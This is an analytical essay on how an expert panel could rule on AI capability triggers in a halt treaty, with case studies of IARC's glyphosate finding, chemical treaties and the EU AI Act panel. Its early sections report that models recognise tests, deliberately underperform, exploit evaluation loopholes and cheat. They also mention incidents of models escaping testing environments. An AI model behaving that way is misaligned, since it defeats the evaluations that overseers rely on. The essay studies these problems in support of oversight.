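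Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models by rewarding successful attempts, works best on the same tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

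METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, Newsroom America reports.

For the example clause, this finding is better evidence than another coding record. Deciding what to investigate is a large part of research, and a model that can't design one useful evaluation probably can't run a research programme alone. A government lawyer might still not want a treaty to rest on the finding, because one organisation's staff graded one kind of proposal from public models. The concerns about the graders and the models are fair, but they could be addressed by using graders from several organisations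 who don't know which proposals came from people, and by testing internal models.

### Models that recognise a test

Capability tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In March, METR (2026) raised a similar concern that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results of Anthropic's assessment of whether the model might sabotage its users or developers.

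How much this should worry a panel depends on numbers nobody has, but an invented example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose the members initially think there is a 15% chance that a model has the capability. The model then fails a test that 80% of capable models would pass if they tried, and that 5% of incapable models would pass by luck. Of every 1,000 such models, 150 are capable, and 30 of those fail. About 808 of the other 850 also fail. The probability that a model has the capability after failing the test is therefore 30 out of 838, or under 4%, which is well below a 10% threshold.

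If half of the capable models recognised the test and held back, 75 would fail on purpose and 15 of the other 75 would fail without holding back, so 90 capable models would fail instead of 30. The probability that a model that fails is capable would then be 90 out of 898, almost exactly 10%. That is right at the threshold, whereas the same failed test cleared the model under the earlier assumption.

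A model that recognizes a test may fail it on purpose, so a panel should worry about test awareness mainly when it is about to clear a model. A success shows that the model has the capability, unless it cheated. Models do cheat, which is why evaluators read transcripts.

Evaluators can partly guard against misleading measurements of a model's capabilities. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that this review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which raised METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Both methods depend on the company's cooperation, and reviewing the reasoning works only as long as models write down what they are doing.

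### A pass with an asterisk

Experts can also disagree about what a successful test shows. Suppose a treaty has a trigger for models that "can break into a well-protected company network unaided". Evaluators build and harden a simulated company network without planting a way in, and a new model breaks into it in every run. But they had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model more initial access than intended.

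Switching off the safeguards doesn't invalidate the test, because the clause covers what the model can do, not what the product will agree to do. The missing defenders are a bigger problem, since a well-protected company presumably employs some. The setup error is the worst of the three for a panel, although it may actually be the least important. If the model also found previously unknown weaknesses, a head start would not explain its success well, and most experts would probably still say it met the clause, but the developer's lawyers would still raise the error first.

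Fixing the mistake and rerunning the test is easy if a run is short and cheap, but not every test is. If this one had been a year-long trial of autonomous research, a similar mistake could have left the panel with no usable evidence.

### How good is expert judgement?

Experts have a poor record of forecasting AI progress, at least on the questions checked so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Both groups gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave the lower estimate. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One missed forecast is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated progress on several standard benchmarks.

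The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys a few hundred experts. It will be more useful for this purpose than a single tournament because it builds a record of how well the same people answer over time. Bengio and colleagues drew on the institute's research for the scenarios and forecasts in their 2026 edition. A halt panel could recruit from such a pool, or at least use its questions to score the panel's own members.

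A ruling, though, should be easier than a forecast because it concerns what a model can do now. Nobody has to guess how much companies will spend or which research ideas will work, and anyone in doubt can run another test.

Direct observation makes AI capabilities easier to judge, but people still get them wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The models are long out of date, and programmers today may well be faster with AI, but the misjudgement is still relevant because these were skilled people judging their own work.

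In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own test results, and because the model had been out for a while without any public reports of it automating a key field.

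That is a sensible way to reach a judgement, but a halt panel could not count on it. METR relied on months of public use to settle the question, and a halt is supposed to prevent that use.

Some claims about the present are also forecasts. The claim that a model "can carry out AI research without human help" is a prediction about what it would do with a computing cluster and a year. If the longest test lasted a week, the experts are extrapolating from a week to a year, and their record on extrapolation is poor. A trigger clause about month-long projects would be easier to judge than one about research in general, because somebody could run the projects as a test.

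With a capability trigger, the experts would at least avoid the harder job of judging how an AI system's abilities could lead to disaster. They would only judge whether the system has the ability named in the trigger, and the treaty's drafters would be responsible for the rest. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on how to model the risks of AI, partly because engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail but cannot do the same for a general-purpose AI system. They add that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists for these risk models.

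### What the panel would need to be able to demand

The panel, or testers acting for it, would need access to models before release, and to models the developer never plans to release. The developer would have to tell them when it had finished training a model and give them the version without safeguards, along with the software its own staff use to get the best performance from it. Testing a weaker set-up than the developer uses would understate the model's capability, even if the model performed as well as it could in that set-up.

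The testers would need tasks that no developer had seen and enough computing power to run them many times. Testing for the example clause could be expensive, because the system being tested uses computing power to do research. The testers would also need the authority to repeat a test after a mistake and to extend the waiting period until they finished.

Experts would need the model's written reasoning, records of what it was trained on, and logs of how the company uses it. The logs are the most likely to reveal a crossed threshold early, because staff will start handing whole projects to a model before anyone designs a test for that ability. Interviews would help experts interpret the logs, preferably with better questions than those in Anthropic's survey. An assurance checklist would be more useful if false answers carried a penalty.

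Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view and tell good evaluators from friendly ones. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, and that "trust us" is therefore a bad basis for standards. The argument is stronger for a panel whose finding would stop a company's work.

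But a finding that a model can do AI research unaided would be most convincing if published with details of how the developer built the model, and those details would help other developers build one too. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts. On a halt panel, the members and testers could see everything, technical experts named by each party could see most of it under secrecy rules, and the public could see the tests, scores and reasoning with trade secrets removed. The panel itself would have to decide what to remove, whereas in November Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could read.

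## What happened to IARC when its findings threatened an industry?

IARC, the WHO's cancer research agency, judges substances only on evidence that anyone can examine, whereas METR's readers had to take its conclusions about Anthropic partly on trust. Since the early 1970s, IARC's expert groups have ruled on whether about a thousand substances and activities can cause cancer. In 2015 one group ruled against glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Lawsuits later made Monsanto's internal emails public, so the dispute shows unusually clearly how a company responds to a scientific finding that could cost it billions.

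### How IARC reaches a finding

About every five years, an outside advisory group recommends substances for review. IARC picks from the list and announces its choices roughly a year before the experts meet (IARC, 2019). Its staff recruit a new working group for each review, looking for scientists with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the members' names and declared interests so that anyone who knows of an undeclared conflict can report it.

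A scientist who has a conflict of interest but also has knowledge the group needs can attend as an "invited specialist" and join the discussion but not the evaluation. Observers, including some from industry, can watch and may speak when the chair allows it, but nobody may lobby the members.

The group meets for about eight days in Lyon, France. Subgroups review the evidence on exposure, cancer in people and animals, and biological mechanisms, and then the whole group agrees on a category. IARC seeks consensus, which it defines as broad agreement rather than unanimity, and the chair may poll the members if they disagree. The published procedure has no voting rule, but in practice a majority can decide, as it did on processed meat in October 2015.

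| Category | Meaning | Usual basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people | Processed meat |
| Group 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals | Glyphosate, red meat |
| Group 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Limited evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals, or strong evidence of a mechanism | Aspartame |
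| Group 3 | Not classifiable | Anything weaker | Coffee |

These categories grade the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer (the hazard), not the probability that it will at a given level of exposure (the risk). A substance that gives cancer to one in ten lifelong users and one that gives it to one in ten thousand both belong in Group 1 if the evidence for each is conclusive. Group 1 includes tobacco, plutonium and processed meat.

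IARC's wording is easy to misread. Unlike "likely" in an IPCC report, "probably" in Group 2A does not stand for any range of probabilities, so nobody could compare it with a 10% threshold. Until 2019 the series also had "carcinogenic risks" in its title, although its purpose was to identify hazards. IARC makes no policy recommendations, but its procedure comes close to one in stating that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health".

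### The finding on glyphosate

In March 2015 a working group of 16 scientists met in Lyon to review five pesticides, including glyphosate. They found limited evidence that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, in people. They also found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that it can damage DNA. Limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals normally put a substance in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans", so they classified glyphosate there.

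In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion. In May 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency found that glyphosate in food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. Because IARC is part of the WHO, the WHO was now associated with two findings that most newspaper readers would have thought contradictory.

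Bernhard Url, then EFSA's director, described IARC's categories as a screening exercise and only one part of a risk assessment, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends its stance on glyphosate as the war of words continues* (2016). That distinction explains why IARC differed from the WHO's food panel, which considered only glyphosate in the diet, but not why it differed from EFSA, which had addressed much the same question about hazard. The European Chemicals Agency, which also classifies hazards without regard to exposure, disagreed with IARC too and declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2017.

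A better explanation is that they had read different studies. European and American regulators relied heavily on unpublished studies commissioned by manufacturers, which IARC's rules generally excluded. IARC also considered research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals, while EFSA's conclusion was about glyphosate itself. In 2019 Charles Benbrook, who had worked as an expert for people suing Monsanto, compared the evidence on DNA damage. He found that the EPA had relied mostly on unpublished industry studies, 99% of which were negative, while IARC had relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which were positive.

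Those figures do not show which body was right. A company has reason to design studies that find nothing, but academics and journals also prefer to publish positive results.

### The scientific case against it

IARC's critics had a serious scientific case, and Monsanto's conduct doesn't weaken it. Much of the evidence of harm in people came from studies that asked lymphoma patients and healthy people which pesticides they had used years before. Patients looking for a cause may remember more pesticide use than healthy people do. The Agricultural Health Study avoids this problem by asking American pesticide users about their exposure before following their health. Its 2017 analysis covered more than 54,000 of them and found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

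Some of the apparent effects in the animal evidence could be due to chance. Suppose researchers test a harmless substance in ten experiments, checking males and females separately for 20 kinds of tumour, with a 5% false positive rate for each comparison. They would make 400 comparisons and should expect about 20 false positives, though real tests for rare tumours produce fewer. A few significant results among so many comparisons therefore prove little unless they recur in similar experiments.

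Tarone (2018), in *On the International Agency for Research on Cancer classification of glyphosate*, made the most pointed criticism. He accepted IARC's criteria and its selection of studies for the sake of argument, but still concluded that the working group had summarised the animal experiments incompletely and reached the wrong category. The animal evidence was important to the classification because limited evidence in people would normally support only Group 2B on its own. The finding on DNA damage might also have supported the higher category, but critics disputed that finding too.

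Others object to classifying hazards at all. The American Chemistry Council's *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* argues that many of the substances IARC lists pose little or no risk, and that the categories lead to alarming headlines. The council represents chemical companies, but its complaint about headlines is fair.

Critics also say that IARC finds almost everything carcinogenic. In a briefing for its member states, IARC (2018) replied that it reviews only substances already under some suspicion, and that about half of its 1,003 evaluations had still ended in Group 3, which means that the evidence is too weak to judge. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but a company whose product IARC reviewed had little hope of being cleared, because IARC had found only one substance to be "probably not" carcinogenic.

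Not all the evidence since then has favoured the critics. About 83% of participants in the Agricultural Health Study had used glyphosate, which left a fairly small comparison group, and participants recalled only imprecisely how much they had used. A 2019 analysis combined the study's most heavily exposed participants with those from earlier studies and found a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A reasonable scientist could have voted for Group 2A or 2B in 2015, and probably still could.

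### Monsanto's campaign

Monsanto knew the date of the meeting and started preparing its response before the working group reached a decision. A company plan from February 2015 proposed to "orchestrate outcry" over the decision. In an email, an employee suggested saving money on a new scientific paper by having Monsanto staff write it and outside scientists sign it, and recalled that the company had handled an earlier review that way in 2000. California Insider's *Journal retracts paper often cited in saying Roundup ingredient glyphosate is safe* dates the email to February 2015 as well.

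According to IARC's briefing, *Forbes* published an article attacking IARC in March 2015 and later withdrew it when the *New York Times* revealed that Monsanto had drafted it. In 2018 a journal attached an expression of concern and long corrections to three more papers on glyphosate, because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's role.

The campaign also reached the members. Le Monde's *In order to save glyphosate, the Monsanto corporation has undertaken an effort* reports that Monsanto's law firm sent the same letter to every member from outside the United States. The letter asked for their drafts and correspondence, and some found it intimidating. Aaron Blair, the epidemiologist who had chaired the group, had to answer questions from Monsanto's lawyers for three hours and 40 minutes.

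Monsanto's observer at the Lyon meeting reported that IARC had followed its rules. Le Monde found that he also offered to help Monsanto with its public statements, as long as they did not name him. His sympathy for the company makes his report more credible, because he had a motive to report any breach.

### Missing data and edited drafts

The news agency Reuters made the most damaging charge against IARC in June 2017. Blair had known before the Lyon meeting about newer results from the Agricultural Health Study, which he had helped to run. Those results showed no link with lymphoma, but he and his colleagues had not yet published them, so the working group never considered them. Domel, who writes for the Texas Farm Bureau, a farmers' organisation, reports that Blair told Reuters the data would have "altered IARC analysis".

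IARC replied that its rules exclude all unpublished data, and that the group had read earlier results from the same study, which also showed no link with lymphoma. The group had given more weight to other studies that did show one. Blair also testified that nothing Monsanto's lawyers showed him had changed his opinion.

Blair's two statements are compatible, because new data can weaken a case without changing a person's mind. But if the newer results had lowered the rating of the human evidence from "limited" to "inadequate", glyphosate might have ended up in Group 2B. IARC says it is inappropriate to speculate about this. The rule on publication worked as intended here, but it still excluded the largest and probably best evidence on people.

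In October 2017 Reuters compared a draft of IARC's glyphosate assessment, which IARC says came from Monsanto, with the published text, and reported that conclusions favourable to glyphosate had been removed. According to IARC, most of the changes concerned a review that a Monsanto scientist had helped to write, and the working group had found that the review gave too little detail to check. That is plausible, though "most" leaves some changes unexplained. Outsiders can't verify IARC's explanation, because the agency keeps drafts secret to protect members from outside pressure. After reporters approached the members, IARC (2017) reminded all parties not to intimidate them.

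Critics also pointed to Christopher Portier, an invited specialist at the meeting who later worked as a paid expert for people suing Monsanto. IARC had already disclosed his part-time job at an environmental group and kept him out of the evaluation because of it. Wild (2018), then IARC's director, told a US House committee that he knew of no factual basis for the claim that Portier had unduly influenced the group. But IARC had no way to stop a participant from later earning money from the finding.

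Other committees also took up the case. One questioned American funding for IARC in 2016, and in 2018 the House Appropriations Committee moved to withhold the money, about $2 million a year, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Congressional committee cuts funding to IARC* (2018). *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* (2018), a commentary partly by former heads of the programme, describes the intervention by members of Congress as part of an industry campaign. The threat seems to have had little lasting effect on IARC's budget, since its later accounts show no unpaid American contributions from before 2024.

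### Aspartame and two simultaneous findings

To avoid repeating the confusion over glyphosate, IARC's member states encouraged IARC and the WHO in 2017 to agree on a procedure for when both assess the same substance. The procedure's biggest public test came in 2023 with aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks.

IARC's working group met in June and put aspartame in Group 2B, based on limited evidence of a link with liver cancer. A separate committee of the WHO and the UN's food agency then assessed the risk and kept the existing safe daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 2,800 milligrams a day, or 9 to 14 cans of diet drink containing 200 to 300 milligrams each.

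The WHO published both findings on 14 July, so that anyone who read "possibly carcinogenic" could also learn how much was safe to drink. This was much better than publishing conflicting statements 14 months apart. But Reuters had reported IARC's category two weeks earlier, before the risk committee had finished its meeting, so until 14 July the public had only the alarming finding.

The joint announcement also drew disagreement from the US Food and Drug Administration, which said the studies did not justify even Group 2B. IARC and the WHO are still revising their procedure, according to IARC's *Director's Report* (2026).

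### A retraction after 25 years

The review that Monsanto's employee recalled in his email was a 2000 paper by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the paper had 614 citations. The email became public in 2017, but researchers and policy documents kept citing the paper without comment.

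In July 2025 Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who had studied the paper's influence, asked the journal to retract it. The editor, Martin van den Berg, said nobody had complained to him before. He investigated within a month and retracted the paper that November, mainly because Monsanto employees appeared to have written parts of it without credit. He also faulted it for relying on unpublished Monsanto studies when others existed.

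The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the paper's acknowledgements made the company's role clear and that regulators worldwide have made their own assessments. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call for the journal to reinstate the paper. The EPA says its next assessment, due for public comment in 2026, will not rely on the paper, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

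### Courts decide what the finding is worth

IARC has no regulatory power, but its finding on glyphosate had legal consequences in California. The state requires warnings on products that contain known carcinogens, and it draws on IARC's classifications to decide which chemicals to list. It added glyphosate in 2017. Federal courts blocked the warning, and an appeals court held in 2023 that the state could not force companies to print a claim that most other agencies rejected.

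Thousands of people with cancer also sued Monsanto for failing to warn them. A Missouri jury awarded one of them, John Durnell, $1.25 million. The US Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear Monsanto's appeal, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

On 25 June the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Hjelmaas (2026), in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, explains that federal pesticide law bars failure-to-warn claims when the EPA has approved a label without a cancer warning. States may not require a label that differs from the federal one, as Durnell's claim would have done. The ruling clears the way for a $7.25 billion settlement of the remaining cases, according to Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings*.

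The justices decided whose judgement controls the label. RFD-TV's *Supreme Court Backs Federal Pesticide Label Authority Nationwide* notes that they did not decide whether glyphosate is safe. IARC has kept its classification, but the finding has lost much of its legal force in the United States because a national regulator disagreed with it.

### Washington turns away

The United States formally left the WHO in January 2026 without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, a debt of $278 million according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. IARC has its own membership and budget, so the withdrawal did not automatically end American membership. But the National Institutes of Health started cutting ties with IARC without a public announcement, according to an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research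 on Cancer (IARC)* (2026).

At the end of May an American delegate still took part in the meeting of IARC's governing council and urged it not to delay a decision on how to share costs. IARC's *Financial Report, Report of the External Auditor, and Financial Statements* (2026) shows that the US had paid nothing in 2025 and owed €2.8 million. Less than two weeks after the meeting, the US government published HHS's *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans*, which accuses IARC of blurring the distinction between hazard and risk and of "advancing politicized narratives" that people cite in American legal disputes.

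In the statement, the American health department complains that IARC equates red meat with tobacco. IARC puts red meat in Group 2A, and tobacco and processed meat in Group 1. Even if red meat and tobacco were in the same group, that would not mean their risks were the same size. IARC has spent much of the eleven years since the glyphosate finding trying to correct this confusion between a substance's category and the size of its risk.

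### If the finding could stop a training run

A capability trigger resembles a hazard classification. A panel that found that a model "can carry out AI research without human help" would be describing what the model can do, but the danger would also depend on who could use it and under what safeguards. The developer would certainly point this out, and could say that the model runs on a sealed network and that the panel has confused hazard with risk, as the chemical industry says of IARC. The parties should state in the treaty whether safeguards count in the ruling, so that the panel doesn't have to defend a choice it never made.

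People mistake IARC's classifications for orders. Under a halt treaty, an expert panel's classification would be an order, so that confusion would disappear, but companies would have a stronger reason to attack it. The treaty would also have to settle in advance whose finding counts. Monsanto benefited greatly from being able to cite the EPA and EFSA against IARC, and an AI developer would look for a favorable assessment from its own government's safety institute.

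A panel that needs a developer's private records could not adopt IARC's rule on published evidence. Publication also doesn't guarantee independence, since the ghostwritten review of 2000 appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. A panel would do better to ask who designed, paid for and wrote up each test, and to obtain the raw results so that others can check them. The journal took eight years to act on Monsanto's emails, and if a panel cleared a model because of a misleading test, a correction that slow would come too late to be useful.

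The members would need legal protection too. IARC's scientists were academics and government researchers who had given up about a week of their time, and some of them then had to deal with a large company's lawyers. Good candidates for a halt panel will know that history. A treaty could make members immune from lawsuits over their rulings and have the institution answer for them instead, though the panel would then have to publish fuller reasons than IARC does. Keeping drafts secret protected IARC's members but made it hard for IARC to disprove the charge that someone had tampered with the text.

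IARC's budget held up better than one might expect, mostly because of how its members share the cost. They split 70% of it equally and divide the rest by the size of their economies, as the Belgian delegate explained in IARC's *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2026). The United States therefore owes about 7% of the annual contributions, only 2.6 times as much as the smallest full contributors, whereas it used to supply about 20% of the WHO's budget. A panel that served three governments could not limit each one's influence this way, because each would pay about a third. The governments could instead pay several years in advance, before the panel had ruled on anyone's model.

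## What follows from a finding that the panel cannot enforce?

IARC's finding on glyphosate had legal force only where someone else had agreed to act on it, as California had. A treaty or law can specify in advance who must respond to an expert finding, by what vote and how soon. The simplest way to compare such arrangements is by their default, meaning what happens if nobody acts on a finding.

### Twenty years of blocked asbestos

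The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, governs international trade in hazardous chemicals but does not ban them. Once the parties list a chemical, each country states whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision.

A chemical becomes a candidate for listing when countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted it. The Chemical Review Committee, made up of 31 experts nominated by governments, checks whether those national bans meet the treaty's criteria. If they do, the committee can recommend listing the chemical, and the parties decide by consensus.

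The committee comes close to issuing rulings, because it applies agreed criteria to particular cases, and it often finds that the criteria are not met. At its 21st meeting, it reviewed 35 notifications of national action on 18 pesticides. Many failed because the country had not based its ban on an evaluation of the risks under its own conditions of use, according to the environmental think tank IISD.

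The committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, in 2005, but governments failed to agree in 2006 and at every meeting since. In 2011 the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. Canada, which still mined asbestos at the time, dropped its opposition the next year and later banned the material, but other countries kept blocking the listing. After the 2017 meeting, a public health specialist complained of "the tyranny of the minority" in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.

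Chrysotile is no longer a special case. In 2025 the parties listed one pesticide, carbosulfan, and some formulations of another, but could not agree on eight other candidates the committee had recommended. One was mercury, which they will discuss again in 2027, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. For another, the weedkiller paraquat, CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers, objected that the national bans did not meet the treaty's requirements, because Malaysia had not carried out a risk evaluation and Mozambique had done only a basic one (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The committee had already decided that point. Narrow criteria make a finding easier to defend, but they also let opponents reopen it by arguing that the criteria were not met.

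Some governments have tried to change the rule. In May 2023, days after the latest failure to list chrysotile, Switzerland, Mali, Australia and others proposed reforms to the listing process. The countries that had blocked chrysotile joined 15 others to defeat the proposals, according to *UN Convention Defiled*, an account by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, which campaigns against asbestos. The United States, which is not a party and attended as an observer, also spoke in favour of consensus.

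The default under Rotterdam is that trade goes on as before. Countries can still ban asbestos at home, and dozens have, so the committee's work isn't wasted. A domestic ban can protect a country's builders from asbestos, but it could not give its people the same protection from a dangerous AI model trained in another country.

### The same insecticide under two treaties

The Stockholm Convention, which covers chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, has much stronger effects. Parties must generally stop making and using a chemical listed for elimination. The convention also has a review committee of 31 government-nominated experts. If attempts to reach consensus fail, the committee can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and the parties by a three-quarters majority.

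The parties to the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions held their 2025 meetings together in Geneva, with many of the same delegates, and both had the insecticide chlorpyrifos on the agenda. The Stockholm parties listed it for elimination, but the Rotterdam parties could not agree on the weaker step of requiring exporters to get an importing country's consent before shipping it.

At that meeting, Russia also opposed listing a group of chemicals used to repel water and grease under the Stockholm Convention. It wanted more research into safer alternatives (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The parties listed the chemicals anyway, with exemptions for particular uses.

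This comparison is imperfect because chlorpyrifos also had exemptions, which probably persuaded some reluctant governments. But the voting rule helps explain why governments bargained for them. A government is better off asking for an exemption when it might lose a vote, even if nobody ever calls one, but has no need to bargain when it can block the decision alone.

Once a chemical is on the list, the people who want to use it have to persuade the parties to allow it. Aircraft makers needed UV-328, an additive that protects materials from sunlight, after governments had listed it. In 2025 the parties reopened a listing to add an exemption for the first time, and many delegates insisted that it must not set a precedent (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025)).

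The Stockholm Convention lets a party reject a new listing of a chemical within a year, and some parties have declared that no new listing binds them until they ratify it. That is tolerable for a pesticide, since a phase-out in 150 countries still achieves most of the benefit. A halt treaty with the same rules would let the one country training the dangerous model opt out.

### The European Union's scientific panel

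The EU already has a scientific panel that can formally warn a regulator about a particular AI model. The AI Act created the panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

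*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets two-year terms for members of the EU's scientific panel and requires at least four-fifths of them to come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The European Commission lists eleven members from elsewhere, including two Americans, one Chinese researcher and Bengio, who sits on all three official AI panels. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. These rules are stricter than those of the UN AI Panel, whose members include a Google DeepMind executive.

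The panel has limited independence from the Commission, which picks its members, appoints the chair on their recommendation, and helps run the secretariat through the AI Office.

The panel's main power is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office. It can do so if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk (European Commission's *Article 90*). That is a low standard of proof. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons, but the panel need not show that the danger is real.

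An alert requires a simple majority of all the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The member leading a task needs the backing of only a third of the panel, or 20 members, to ask the Commission to demand information from a company. It makes sense to require less support for such a request than for an alert. The AI Office can refuse the request if it finds it unnecessary or disproportionate.

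The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information, and the alert doesn't count as complete until that information arrives. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert.

According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*). But the binding article provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

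### What an alert could lead to

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel (European Commission's *Article 92*). Under procedural rules from July (European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026), it can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the company's own staff have. METR had to negotiate with Anthropic for much less access. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging so that it cannot watch the evaluation.

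If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it (European Commission's *Article 93*). In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

Article 93 gives the Commission no explicit power to stop training, and its strongest measures concern the European market. If the panel warned that an American company's new model "can carry out AI research without human help", the Commission could keep the model away from European customers, but the company might not have planned to sell it yet. The company could go on using the model in California to build the next one.

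Even the Act's application to past incidents is disputed. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026. On 9 October it held a special meeting on recent incidents in which AI companies lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing'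 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Calling this a failure of the panel would be unfair, since the panel was four months old when it took up the incidents. The Commission was already asking questions, so an alert would have added little except the two-week deadline. An alert should be more useful when the regulator is reluctant to investigate, but nobody has tested it in that situation.

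Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full enforcement powers a year later. The plan went wrong without anyone having to block an alert, because the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026 and there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

### Why governments listened on ozone

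The Montreal Protocol's expert panels cannot give governments orders either, yet governments have repeatedly tightened the treaty after reading their reports. The protocol, signed in 1987, controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It first required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, after the panels' first reports, governments agreed to phase out these CFCs by 2000. Two years later they moved the date up to 1996.

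The treaty requires governments to review its controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals that deplete it. A government cannot prevent a report by staying quiet, because the panels don't need a request to produce one.

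The technology panel probably did as much as the atmospheric scientists to speed up the phase-out of CFCs. Its committees included engineers from companies that used the chemicals, who could say from experience which uses had a workable substitute and how soon others might. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, gives the panel's assessments much of the credit. The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on the treaty's trade measures. Parties had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Both explanations are plausible, and the two factors reinforced each other, since joining cost less once substitutes were available. From 1990 a fund also helped developing countries pay for the change.

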